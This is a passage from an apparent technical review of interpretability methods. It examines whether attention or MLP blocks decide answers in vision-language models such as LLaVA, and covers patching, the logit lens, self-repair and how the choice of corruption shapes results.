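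| from about 9 | first answer words, such as "yes" | no consistent answer words until after layer 15 |
| 16 to 25 | words such as "wood", "material" and "color" | answer words such as "yes" and "true", with growing confidence |
| final layer | a line break or a full stop | the answer |

The contrast in layers 16 to 25 is the most direct support for the claim that attention carries cues and MLP blocks produce decisions, but it comes from case studies. The main text has a heat map for LLaVA on a question about an action, and the appendix has two more, for LLaVA on a material and InstructBLIP on an indoor object. Wang and colleagues use colour as their example of a cue in their high-level summary of the finding, but none of these heat maps is for a colour question, and no display shows an attention output that reads as "red" or "blue". The word "color" does appear in the attention outputs described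 for questions such as "Is the chair made of wood?", but only as the name of a property, without a specific colour.

The cue words may also come from the question instead of the image. In the action case, attention outputs favour "hold", "woman" and "ski", all of which appear in the sample question for that category, "Is the woman holding the skis?" In the material example, "wood" is also in the question. The last token can attend to the question as easily as to the picture, so an attention output that reads as "wood" may have come from the text, in which case it would look the same for a metal chair. Questions with the answer "no" could settle this. If the chair is metal and the question asks about wood, an attention output that reads as "metal" must have come from the picture. The same test for colour would ask whether a black shirt is blue and look for "black".

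The early "yes" in the attention outputs appears about six layers before MLP outputs consistently favour answer words, which fits poorly with the proposal that attention carries the cue and MLP blocks decide. Attention may be producing a preliminary answer. Alternatively, a head may be copying "yes" from the prompt, which lists "Yes" and "No" as the permitted answers, and this would produce the same result whatever the image contains.

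The same caution applies to the MLP blocks. An output that puts both "yes" and "no" among its top words may only reflect that the question calls for one of the two. Measuring how the gap between their logits changes when a red shirt is edited to green would help locate the decision. Wang and colleagues show the top five words and their logits for single cases, without averaging over the dataset or comparing original and edited images.

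### From peaks to a division of labour

In LLaVA, the attention and MLP peaks are only two layers apart. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for either peak, though they resampled their test questions 1,000 times to check the accuracy gains from rescaling heads. If the curves are flat near the top, a different sample of questions could move a peak by two layers or reverse the order of the peaks. The ten-layer gap in InstructBLIP is much harder to explain by sampling.

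The architecture partly explains why attention acts before the MLP blocks, since only attention can bring the difference between two photographs to the last token. But attention does not have to peak first, because later attention modules could keep adding to the answer up to layer 32. The position of the peaks is therefore a real finding, although some lag between attention and MLP blocks would be expected under almost any account of how the model answers.

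The argument also depends on where the peaks are, not on how high they are. If the MLP peak in layer 18 were half as high as the attention peak in layer 16, the order would be the same, but the case that MLP blocks decide the answer would be weaker.

An early attention peak also doesn't show what information attention delivers. The group experiment suggests that by layer 16 the models depend more on the question's positions than on the visual tokens. The attention module in layer 16 may therefore be collecting information from the question's positions, where both attention and MLP outputs had large effects in layers 6 to 12. It could be carrying the result of a comparison already made there, or only the colour. The patching scores are consistent with both accounts, and the lens readings favour the colour account only if the cue words come from the picture.

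V-SEAM measures only the correct answer's logit, not the competing answer's. In Heimersheim and Nanda's experience, this metric still tends to work. Comparing two runs of the same question also removes many of the contributions that raise "yes" and "no" together.

Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers does not remove the rest. Suppose a block adds 1 to the "yes" logit when a photograph looks natural and nothing when part of it looks repainted, whatever the colour of the shirt. Restoring its output raises the correct logit by 1 when the answer is "yes" and by 0 when it is "no", so its average score is 0.5. If the score were the correct logit minus the incorrect one, the effects would be +1 and −1, which cancel out.

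It is unclear how much this affects the peaks in V-SEAM. When Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on GPT-2 XL using noise as the corruption, switching from probability to logit difference reversed which token positions mattered more.

Showing that MLP blocks decide the answer would also require evidence that the model needs those blocks. Wang and colleagues remove attention heads one at a time and in groups, but they do not remove any MLP blocks. They show that patching in a clean MLP output at layer 18 or 23 helps restore a lost answer, but they do not test whether LLaVA could still tell a red shirt from a green one without the MLP block in layer 18.

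Despite this, two observations hold. In both models, the most influential attention output at the last token comes earlier than the most influential MLP output. In the examples shown, attention outputs in the second half of the network also tend towards words about the content of the question or picture, while MLP outputs tend towards words that could be the answer. Concluding that MLP blocks make the decision would require measuring how much each kind of block adds to the gap between "yes" and "no".

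### The margin between the right and the wrong answer

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a measure in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer and subtracted the highest logit of any other token from the correct token's logit. Their questions came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, so the answers are again "yes" or "no". They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open VLMs, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

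In LLaVA, the correct answer began to pull ahead only around layer 21. Mann and colleagues place the peak of this process at layer 24, and the margin reached its maximum of 9.20 logits in layer 31. When they split the update at the peak into attention and MLP contributions, MLP blocks accounted for 82.1% of it in LLaVA, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL and 47.6% in PaliGemma.

This independently supports the idea that MLP blocks write most of the answer in LLaVA, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Mann and colleagues describe the percentages in one place as shares of the growth in the margin and in another as the relative magnitudes of the two updates. If they are magnitudes, they could overstate the MLP's share of the decision, because a large MLP output may point mostly in directions unrelated to "yes" or "no". The percentages also cover only one layer in each model. In PaliGemma,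 attention's share is slightly more than half, so even on this measure the pattern does not hold for every VLM.

The depths are also hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of V-SEAM. Its most influential MLP output in LLaVA is in layer 18, about three layers before the correct answer starts to separate from its competitors in Mann and colleagues' data. If both results are right, much of the layer 18 MLP block's effect on the answer probably comes through later layers, which might, for example, turn information it prepares into an answer. This would also fit the lens readings, in which MLP outputs favour answer words soon after layer 15. The blocks could first make both "yes" and "no" more likely and only later favour one of them. The two studies used different questions, and the logit lens can miss information in a form it does not read, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

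Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for components whose effects differ between correct answers and hallucinations, in which the model reports an object that is not there. They patched attention and MLP outputs separately in five VLMs, using 1,000 POPE questions per model and corrupting the visual tokens with noise. They scored each patch by the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's. LLaVA-v1.6-7B has 32 attention modules and 32 MLP blocks, and 48 of these 64 components met the criteria, so at least 16 of each kind did.

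These effects also overlapped heavily. Liu, Zhong and colleagues sorted the blocks in each model into a group that supports correct answers and a group linked to hallucinations, then restored each group as a whole. The joint effect averaged only 0.32 times the sum of the separate effects and never exceeded 0.69 times. Many blocks apparently carry the same information. If so, the highest-scoring layer is one contributor among many, and a statement such as "attention at layer 16, MLP at layer 18" gives only the two peaks of a broad and partly redundant process.

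### When the answer is the cue

In a yes/no question about colour, the cue is a word such as "red" and the answer is "yes" or "no", so researchers can use the logit lens to tell them apart. This is a good reason to begin with such questions, but the contrast in vocabulary may depend on the format. If the question is "What colour is the shirt?" and the shirt is red, "red" is both the cue and the answer, so an attention output that favours the cue already favours the answer.

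*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also distinguishes the evidence from the answer in its analysis of visual tokens. In a counting task, the evidence may correspond to a word such as "legs" and the answer to "3". They are the same only when the answer word also names what is visible, as when identifying a colour.

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA models the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They asked for every animal in the image and had the answer begin with "I see a". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, rotating the drawing slightly was enough to shift the preferred answer from the duck to the rabbit. The researchers then measured direct contributions to the logits of the tokens for "bird" and "rabbit". Both logits rose in the later layers, and the contribution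 from attention to the visual tokens was strongest in the middle-to-late layers.

Here attention directly raised the logits for both candidate animals, so in V-SEAM's terms it delivered the cue and helped produce the answer in one step. This does not mean that attention determined which animal LLaVA answered with, because that depends on the difference between the two logits.

Results for individual heads also do not fit a simple rule that attention outputs contain cues and MLP outputs contain answers. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the logit lens to the five heads with the highest attribution scores for each example. Some heads were clearly associated with the final answer, while others were only weakly related to it or mainly encoded the background.

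Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they traced only yes/no questions and that their results may not cover counting, sorting or multi-step reasoning. The results may not cover open questions about colour either. Researchers could test this with GQA, which includes yes/no questions ("Is the apple red?"), open questions ("What color is the apple?") and questions with two options ("Is it red or blue?"). Hudson and Manning also recorded which answers follow from which, so the answer "red" to the open question settles the yes/no versions. Researchers could run the same original and edited photographs with all three forms. If attention and MLP blocks played the same roles in each, MLP outputs would supply most of the difference between "red" and "blue" in the open form, as they are supposed to do for "yes" and "no". If attention supplied most of it instead, the split reported in V-SEAM would be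 specific to yes/no questions, where the model has to convert a colour into a different word before it can answer.

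## Does a high causal score show where the decision is made?

When a patch at one block restores a lost answer, saying that the model "decides" there can mean at least three things in this research. "Decides" can refer to the layer where researchers can first read the answer from the last token's vector, the component that selects between the competing answers, or the component that adds most to the winning logit. One block could do all of this, but in the best-studied case different components do different parts.

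### Selecting an answer and writing it

In the names task, GPT-2 small has to choose the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this choice through 26 attention heads. Three of them, called name movers, are in layers 9 and 10. They copy a name to the last token and raise its logit directly. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 largely determine which name the name movers copy, by steering their attention away from the repeated name.

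The researchers tested the four earlier heads by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right one had. These heads select the answer that the name movers write.

The selecting heads' outputs contain two signals, one about the identity of the repeated name and one about its position. Inverting only the position signal gave a logit difference of −0.99, while inverting only the identity signal gave 1.77. Most of the selection therefore depends on where the name appears in the sentence, so the logit lens may not show a name in these outputs. A head in a VLM could similarly direct a later head to the right image patch without carrying any colour information itself.

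Each meaning of "decides" calls for its own test:

| Meaning | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer becomes readable | Read the last token's vector after every layer | The right answer leads the wrong one from this layer onward, over many questions |
| A component selects the answer | Exchange its output between two runs with opposite answers, and trace what it depends on | The answers change places, and no earlier component has already made the choice |
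| A component adds most to the winning logit | Measure direct contributions with later blocks held fixed | It supplies the largest share of the gap between the two answers |

A patching peak does not by itself show where the decision is made. V-SEAM's MLP peak in LLaVA comes before the layer at which the right answer starts to lead in Mann and colleagues' data. A block can also restore an answer by passing on a choice made earlier, and its score includes the effects of later blocks' responses.

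### Tracing a single route

Path patching separates a block's own contribution from these later responses by restoring the block's output along only one route and keeping the old value everywhere else.

Take one layer at the last token of the green-shirt run. The vector h enters the layer, the attention module adds a, and the MLP block computes m(h + a). Let a* be the attention output from the red-shirt run. There are now three possible patches:

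ordinary patch: h + a* + m(h + a*)

attention straight to the output: h + a* + m(h + a)

attention through the MLP block: h + a + m(h + a*)

In the last layer, if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, the effects of the two routes on the yes-minus-no difference add up exactly to the effect of the ordinary patch. Most of an attention module's effect will take the straight route if the module writes the answer itself, and will run through m if it passes information to the MLP block instead. In the red-and-green worked example, the shares were 0.2 and 0.8.

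Earlier layers have many more routes to the logits, and the result depends on which later components the researchers freeze. Wang, Variengien and colleagues froze all the other attention heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so a route from a head through an MLP block to the logits counted as "direct". This suited a study of how heads affect one another, but it could not test V-SEAM's claim, because an attention module that only supplied a colour to an MLP block would appear to write the answer. Testing that claim requires freezing the MLP outputs as well.

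Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of routes in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They rewrite the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. Researchers can then give the original input to the routes they consider important and a different input to all the others. If the output hardly changes, the chosen routes account for the behaviour.

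They tried this on a well-known account of how transformers continue a repeated phrase, in which one attention head marks each token with the token before it and a later head uses the mark to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the three parts of this account explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the later heads' effect when tested separately. Together they explained only 28.2%, and adding further routes raised this to 48.6%. The claim that attention fetches the colour and the MLP block decides the answer is a similarly simple account of a much larger model, and it could also be right about each step while leaving out most of what happens.

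Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that localisation does not show what a component computes. Suppose path patching showed that attention affects LLaVA's answer mainly through an MLP block. The attention output could still contain either the shirt's colour or a verdict that the MLP block only amplifies. Asking "Is the shirt green?" and "Is the shirt red?" about a green shirt would help separate these cases, because the correct answers are "yes" and "no" respectively. Researchers could copy the attention output from the first question's run into the second question's run. If it carries only the colour, the answer should stay "no", but if it carries the verdict, the answer should move towards "yes".

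In 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. V-SEAM's scores, also from 2025, come from ordinary patches.

### When other components make up the loss

Removing a block to test whether it makes the decision can mislead, because other parts of the network may compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed all three name movers, other heads took over the copying, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The team suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

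McGrath and colleagues found that later modules can compensate for a change to an earlier one even in a model trained without dropout. In a 32-layer language model, they replaced the output of one attention module at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, replacing the attention output in layer 18 made the attention module in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which often lowered the logit of the favoured token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

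The behaviour of the late MLP blocks matters particularly for V-SEAM's claim. A block can have a large effect on the winning answer by suppressing it, so an MLP block that responds strongly to the favoured token did not necessarily produce its lead. The evidence must therefore include the sign of the block's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of language models when they replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the replacement. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the last token's vector by a scale S that depends on its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

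change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution therefore appears unnecessary, even though no other component has replaced it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Rescaling alone cannot turn "yes" into "no", because it multiplies both logits by the same factor, so the sign of the logit difference is safer evidence here than the size of one logit.

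Tests of single components can also miss backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the names task and found that removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of one component at a time in the intact model.

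To address this, they remove the main components first and then see which of the others have become more important. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

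If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may have been elsewhere, but the patched component may also need another component that is still corrupted, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, or later layers may have cancelled its effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the common but unsafe rule that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere. Similarly, to show that LLaVA does not use the MLP block in layer 18, researchers would have to remove it both on its own and after disabling the components that could replace it.

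### How far an ablation moves the model

Rushing and Nanda suspected that some self-repair is a side effect of putting a model into states that no input would produce. Setting an output to zero, known as zero ablation, is especially likely to do this. For one head in a small model, zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while substituting an output from other text reduced it on 90.66% of them. They advise researchers to freeze the normalisation, use path patching, or avoid zero ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had also found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant.

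Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure how far an ablation goes. They compare two matched inputs with opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's values on the two inputs, and Δ its value on the opposite input minus its value on the current one. Setting the neuron to v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite input.

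Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a red shirt and 4 for a green one. Setting it to zero in the red run gives a dose of −9 and moves it far past its value for green. In the green run, the dose is +9, which also moves it further in the green direction. Zeroing the neuron would therefore damage correct "yes" answers to "Is the shirt red?" and strengthen correct "no" answers, even though the researchers meant only to remove information.

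Replacing the neuron's value with an average gives a dose near 0 over a balanced dataset, but the dose can be large for individual pairs whose values are close. V-SEAM's patches avoid this problem by exchanging outputs between matched photographs, but its ablations of attention heads do not control the dose.

Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect. Llama-3-8B had a single such neuron, in layer 18, which raises the logits of words such as "true" and "yes" and lowers those of "false". This is good evidence that MLP blocks can contribute heavily to a choice between two answers. However, the task involves no images, and the researchers searched only components whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth.

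This neuron shows that a component can be the largest single contributor to an answer without being able to reverse it by itself. In the intact model, the margins for true and false statements added up to 7.78. Giving the neuron its value from the opposite statement reduced the total to 3.67, so the correct verdict still led on average.

The same experiments suggest a simpler explanation of self-repair, in which no backup switches on. Instead, components that already oppose the main neurons' signal in the intact model oppose it less when it weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and one task is not enough to settle this. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could look for opposing components before removing anything.

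### Patching only part of a vector

Some studies patch a single direction within a vector to try to change only the colour. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that such a patch can act through a dormant pathway, one the model does not use for the inputs being tested.

A vector with two entries shows how. The first entry is +1 for a red shirt and −1 for a green one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both shirts, and later layers add twice its value to the yes-minus-no difference. The red vector is therefore (1, 0) and the green vector is (−1, 0). Copying the whole red vector into the green run doesn't change the yes-minus-no difference, because the second entry stays at 0.

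Now suppose the researchers patch only the diagonal direction, along which both entries rise together. To match the red vector along the diagonal, they must add (1, 1) to the green vector. The result is (0, 1), a combination of values that neither photograph produces, yet the yes-minus-no difference rises by 2.

Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed the claim that subspace patches mislead in this way. The dispute is partly about what the patch is supposed to show. In the example, changing the diagonal direction does change the answer, so the result is sound evidence about how to steer the model. It would mislead only as evidence that the model normally uses this direction to answer questions about red and green shirts. Patching the full vector as well exposes the difference. V-SEAM's comparison of attention and MLP outputs avoids this problem because it patches whole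 outputs, but studies that search for a "colour direction" do not.

### Limits of the logit lens

The layer at which an answer becomes readable depends on how it is read. The logit lens can miss an answer that the model represents differently in earlier layers and converts later, so a blank or garbled reading at layer 10 is weak evidence that the answer is absent. Ahmad and colleagues likewise argue that scoring single components with the unembedding matrix becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

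The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the fixed unembedding with a learned one that matches the model's final output more closely. It can reveal an answer that the logit lens misses. But because it is learned, it can also pick up information that predicts the answer but that the model doesn't use. If a tuned lens finds the answer at an early layer, an intervention is still needed to confirm that the model uses that information.

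A clear reading at one layer may also not persist in later layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, while the contributions of layers further apart were not opposed in this way. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and both attention modules and MLP blocks contributed to it.

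This happens in ordinary runs, without ablation. If Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, behaves the same way, an MLP output in layer 18 that reads as "yes" could lose part of its effect in layer 19. This needs checking, because the study did not include Vicuna and found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Applying a lens to the residual stream over several layers would show whether the "yes" survives, which reading one block's output cannot do.

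### Four criteria for an intervention in a VLM

Most of these tests come from language models. Juanico and Atienza (2026), in *FLIP*, proposed a set of checks specifically for VLMs. Their starting point is that an intervention may change an answer because it affects how the model uses the image, or simply because it disturbs the model. They accept an effect as task-related only if it meets four criteria:

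- As the intervention gets stronger, its effect goes through distinct stages instead of appearing at one convenient setting.
- A related visual ability changes in the expected direction.
- The effect disappears when the researchers shuffle the features of the vector.
- A control task does not show the same improvement.

This was tested on the final normalised vector, just before the model computes its logits, by raising every entry below a chosen threshold to that threshold. In Qwen3-VL-4B, on 7,056 image-prompt pairs, low thresholds did almost nothing. At a threshold of 0, the share of objects that the model located correctly rose by 5.9 percentage points, and counting error fell by about 12%. At a threshold of 1, that share fell by 53 points. Shuffling the features removed the gain. Accuracy on questions about left and right did not improve.

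The same intervention on the outputs of earlier layers failed to meet all four criteria, even when Juanico and Atienza adjusted the thresholds for each of three layers. They do not conclude that those layers lack the relevant information. The result also does not show whether attention or MLP blocks decide the answer, because the final vector contains the sum of all their outputs and every answer has to pass through it.

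The criteria are more useful than the site. To apply them to the MLP block in layer 18 of LLaVA, one would add a growing fraction of the difference between the block's red-shirt and green-shirt outputs. The answer to "Is the shirt red?" should move steadily towards "yes", and the answer to "What colour is the shirt?" should move towards "red". Shuffling the entries of the added vector should remove both effects. The answer to "Does the shirt have long sleeves?" should stay the same, which would rule out a block that only makes "yes" more likely.

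### From a patching peak to a tested claim

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for components that may matter, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed explanation. V-SEAM's layer-by-layer scores are exploratory. For the kinds of question in the sample, they identify where the difference between the original and edited photographs affects the answer.

To confirm the division of labour, researchers would first have to name the attention modules and MLP blocks thought to carry it out. They would then run the model on the red shirt and replace the outputs of all the others with those from the green-shirt run. If the explanation is complete, the answer should remain "yes". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide range of prompts for this stage, which here would mean many objects and colours and both possible answers. They also recommend comparing several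 metrics.

Passing this test would not rule out error. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a proposed set with only half the helpful components can seem to recover all of a model's performance if it also leaves out the components that work against the answer. They consider this problem unsolved.

The names task shows that a set of heads can easily score well and still be incomplete. The 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, and a simpler set without the backup heads came about as close to the full model. The researchers then removed the same heads from both the 26-head set and the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. For some choices of heads, the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the model's original 3.56.

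## How does the way the image is corrupted change which block looks causal?

Patching restores only what differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the choice of corruption affects which blocks can score highly. For V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues repainted one region of a photograph. Other researchers have added random noise to the image, swapped it for another photograph, or kept the image and changed the words of the question. They have located the answer in different parts of the network.

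### Noise and replacement in text models

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the same text prompts. The first, which Meng and colleagues had used, added random noise to the subject's word vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of the word vectors. The second replaced the subject with a similar one of the same length, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, and each prompt in a pair served as the corrupted version of the other.

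They then restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. This weakens the best-known evidence that middle MLP blocks recall facts, because Meng and colleagues found their peak using noise.

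But noise does not always exaggerate the role of MLP blocks. When GPT-J solved short addition and subtraction problems, replacing the numbers gave an MLP peak up to four times as strong as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because noise can put a model into states that no ordinary input produces. They saw signs of this in the names task. On ordinary prompts, the name movers, which copy a name to the last token, give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a replacement, they focus on the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, giving them 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a replacement (a recovery rate of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had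 evidently caused other damage that restoring these heads did not repair.

The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda replaced. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Patching between these two prompts detected three of the four heads that select the name, but only one of the three name movers, which write it. When they instead replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers and none of the heads that select the name.

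V-SEAM's patching experiments change the image but not the question. If the image shows a red shirt, changing "red" to "green" in the question would also reverse the answer, but different blocks might then look causal.

### Why noise can hide early blocks

For a small change in a block's output, the effect of a patch on the logit difference D is approximately

(b_clean − b_corrupted) · ∇D

Here b is the block's output vector, and the gradient ∇D measures how strongly D responds to each entry of b in the corrupted run. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ranks visual tokens with a similar formula, using the log probability of the answer in place of D.

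The corruption affects both the difference in a block's output between the two runs and the gradient it is multiplied by. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that process the person, but not those that represent that the answer should be a country. Similarly, if the corruption changes only a shirt's colour, patching misses blocks that only detect that it is a shirt. The corruption also determines the gradient, because it sets the state of everything that isn't patched.

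A toy model shows how much the choice of corruption can matter. One early block sets s to 1 if it recognises a shirt and 0 otherwise. Another sets c to +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 if it cannot detect a colour. A later block combines them, so that D = 2sc. With a clean photograph of a red shirt, D is 2.

| Corruption | s | c | D, corrupted | D after restoring s | D after restoring c | D after restoring the later block |
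|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt repainted green | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the shirt is repainted, the colour block and the later block each restore the answer. With noise, only the later block does. Because the noise removes both the shirt and its colour, restoring just one of them is not enough to restore the answer, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

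This can explain why noise sometimes shifts the apparent cause towards late layers, but not why it strengthened a peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. One possible reason for the stronger peak is that replacement introduces a competing answer, whereas noise may not introduce a strong one. After replacement, "The Colosseum" still favours "Rome" through every unpatched part of the model.

### Noise on BLIP's image embeddings

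Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied noise to BLIP, whose question encoder takes in the image through cross-attention and passes its output to an answer decoder. They chose questions about colour because BLIP answered 80.23% of these correctly, compared with 26.30% for locations and 3.27% for counting. (Part of the counting problem was that BLIP wrote digits where the dataset expected words.)

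Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 vectors that the question encoder receives from the image encoder, then restored the state of one token at one layer at a time and measured the recovery rate in probability. Averaged over 200 questions, only the question encoder's last layer had a large effect. In the decoder, the last three of the 12 layers mattered most. They suggested that the image might be irrelevant until the final layers, or that the final layers might override what earlier ones contribute.

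BLIP's architecture makes the second explanation more likely. The image vectors remain corrupted in the patched run, so if researchers restore a token in the middle of the question encoder, every later layer can add corrupted image information to it again. A token restored in the last layer goes straight to the decoder. This favors the last layer in the patching results, even if earlier layers contribute most to the answer.

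The strength of the noise is another difficulty. Palit and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, to avoid noise so weak that patching was trivial or so strong that recovery was impossible. In one place they describe the noise as added to the vectors, and in another as a multiplier with a mean of 1. If they multiplied all 577 vectors by a single random number, that number would be negative in about 42% of draws, reversing the direction of every vector, which no photograph is likely to do.

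Their experiment also cannot separate the effects of attention modules and MLP blocks, because each patch replaces a token's whole state after a layer. Golovanevsky and colleagues later described it as a study of the decoder's MLP layers, which overstates what it can show about them.

### Pairs of photographs that differ in one property

Golovanevsky and colleagues' method, NOTICE, avoids noise by pairing photographs whose labels differ in one element. In one pair, the first photograph shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differ in the state of an object, such as a modern and an ancient building, or in a person's facial expression. Each question offers two answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and the correct one comes first in half of the questions.

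They compared these pairs with noise in BLIP by restoring the outputs of MLP blocks, self-attention and cross-attention separately at each question token and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. With the paired photographs, MLP blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects. With noise, only the last MLP layers stood out, and the attention results showed no meaningful pattern. This fits the small model above, in which noise leaves only the later block able to restore the answer.

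The result for pairs does not seem to depend on having two separate photographs, since repainting part of a photograph with an image generator produced a very similar pattern.

One of their arguments for trusting the pairs is that other studies, including Meng and colleagues', also found middle MLP layers important. This is weak support, because Meng and colleagues used noise, and the peak they found shrank when Zhang and Nanda used replacement instead. A better argument is that both images in a pair are natural, so neither run should push the model far outside its normal range.

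However, the pairs are less precise than V-SEAM's edits. Two photographs of animals lying on grass can also differ in pose, lighting and background, and a patch restores all these differences along with the animal. The sample is also selective, because the patching experiments used questions BLIP had answered correctly, and BLIP gave exactly the expected answer to only 16.1% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects.

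### Do LLaVA's important heads look at the object?

In LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues found the largest effects at the label that opens the model's turn, at the end of the prompt. Restoring one attention head there changed the logit difference by up to 0.4 on average, compared with at most 0.016 at the correct answer's position in the question.

They then looked for heads whose effects were at least two standard deviations above average in all three datasets, both when they changed the image and when they changed the text. Seven heads in LLaVA met this test. Attention maps in LLaVA usually contain a few uninformative patches with very high weights. The seven heads reduced the weight on these outliers and spread their attention evenly over the other patches, and none concentrated on the relevant object. In BLIP, by contrast, a cross-attention head in layer 3 linked nouns to the parts of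 the image showing them, and linked emotion words to the mouth.

This counts against a simple version of the V-SEAM account, in which an attention head attends to the shirt and copies its colour. But Golovanevsky and colleagues analysed attention maps only for the seven heads that mattered under both image and text corruption. That selection could exclude a head that copies colour from the image, since such a head should matter most when the image changes. They list another 12 heads in LLaVA that were important only under image corruption, and a head that attends to the shirt could be among them. These 12 are in layers 14 to 20, around V-SEAM's attention peak in layer 16.

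A head could also carry the shirt's colour without attending to the shirt, by getting it from a word in the question or from visual tokens elsewhere in the picture.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) provide some evidence that visual tokens outside an object can carry information about it. They restored individual visual tokens in the image encoders of several VLMs and compared each token's causal score with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object. In LLaVA-1.5, the correlation was about 0.05. In CLIP, a separate model that scores how well images match text, some of the most influential tokens did not overlap the object.

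However, their measure of overlap exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Their main example is a token with a causal score of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, about what we would expect from such a patch.

### Changing the question and keeping the picture

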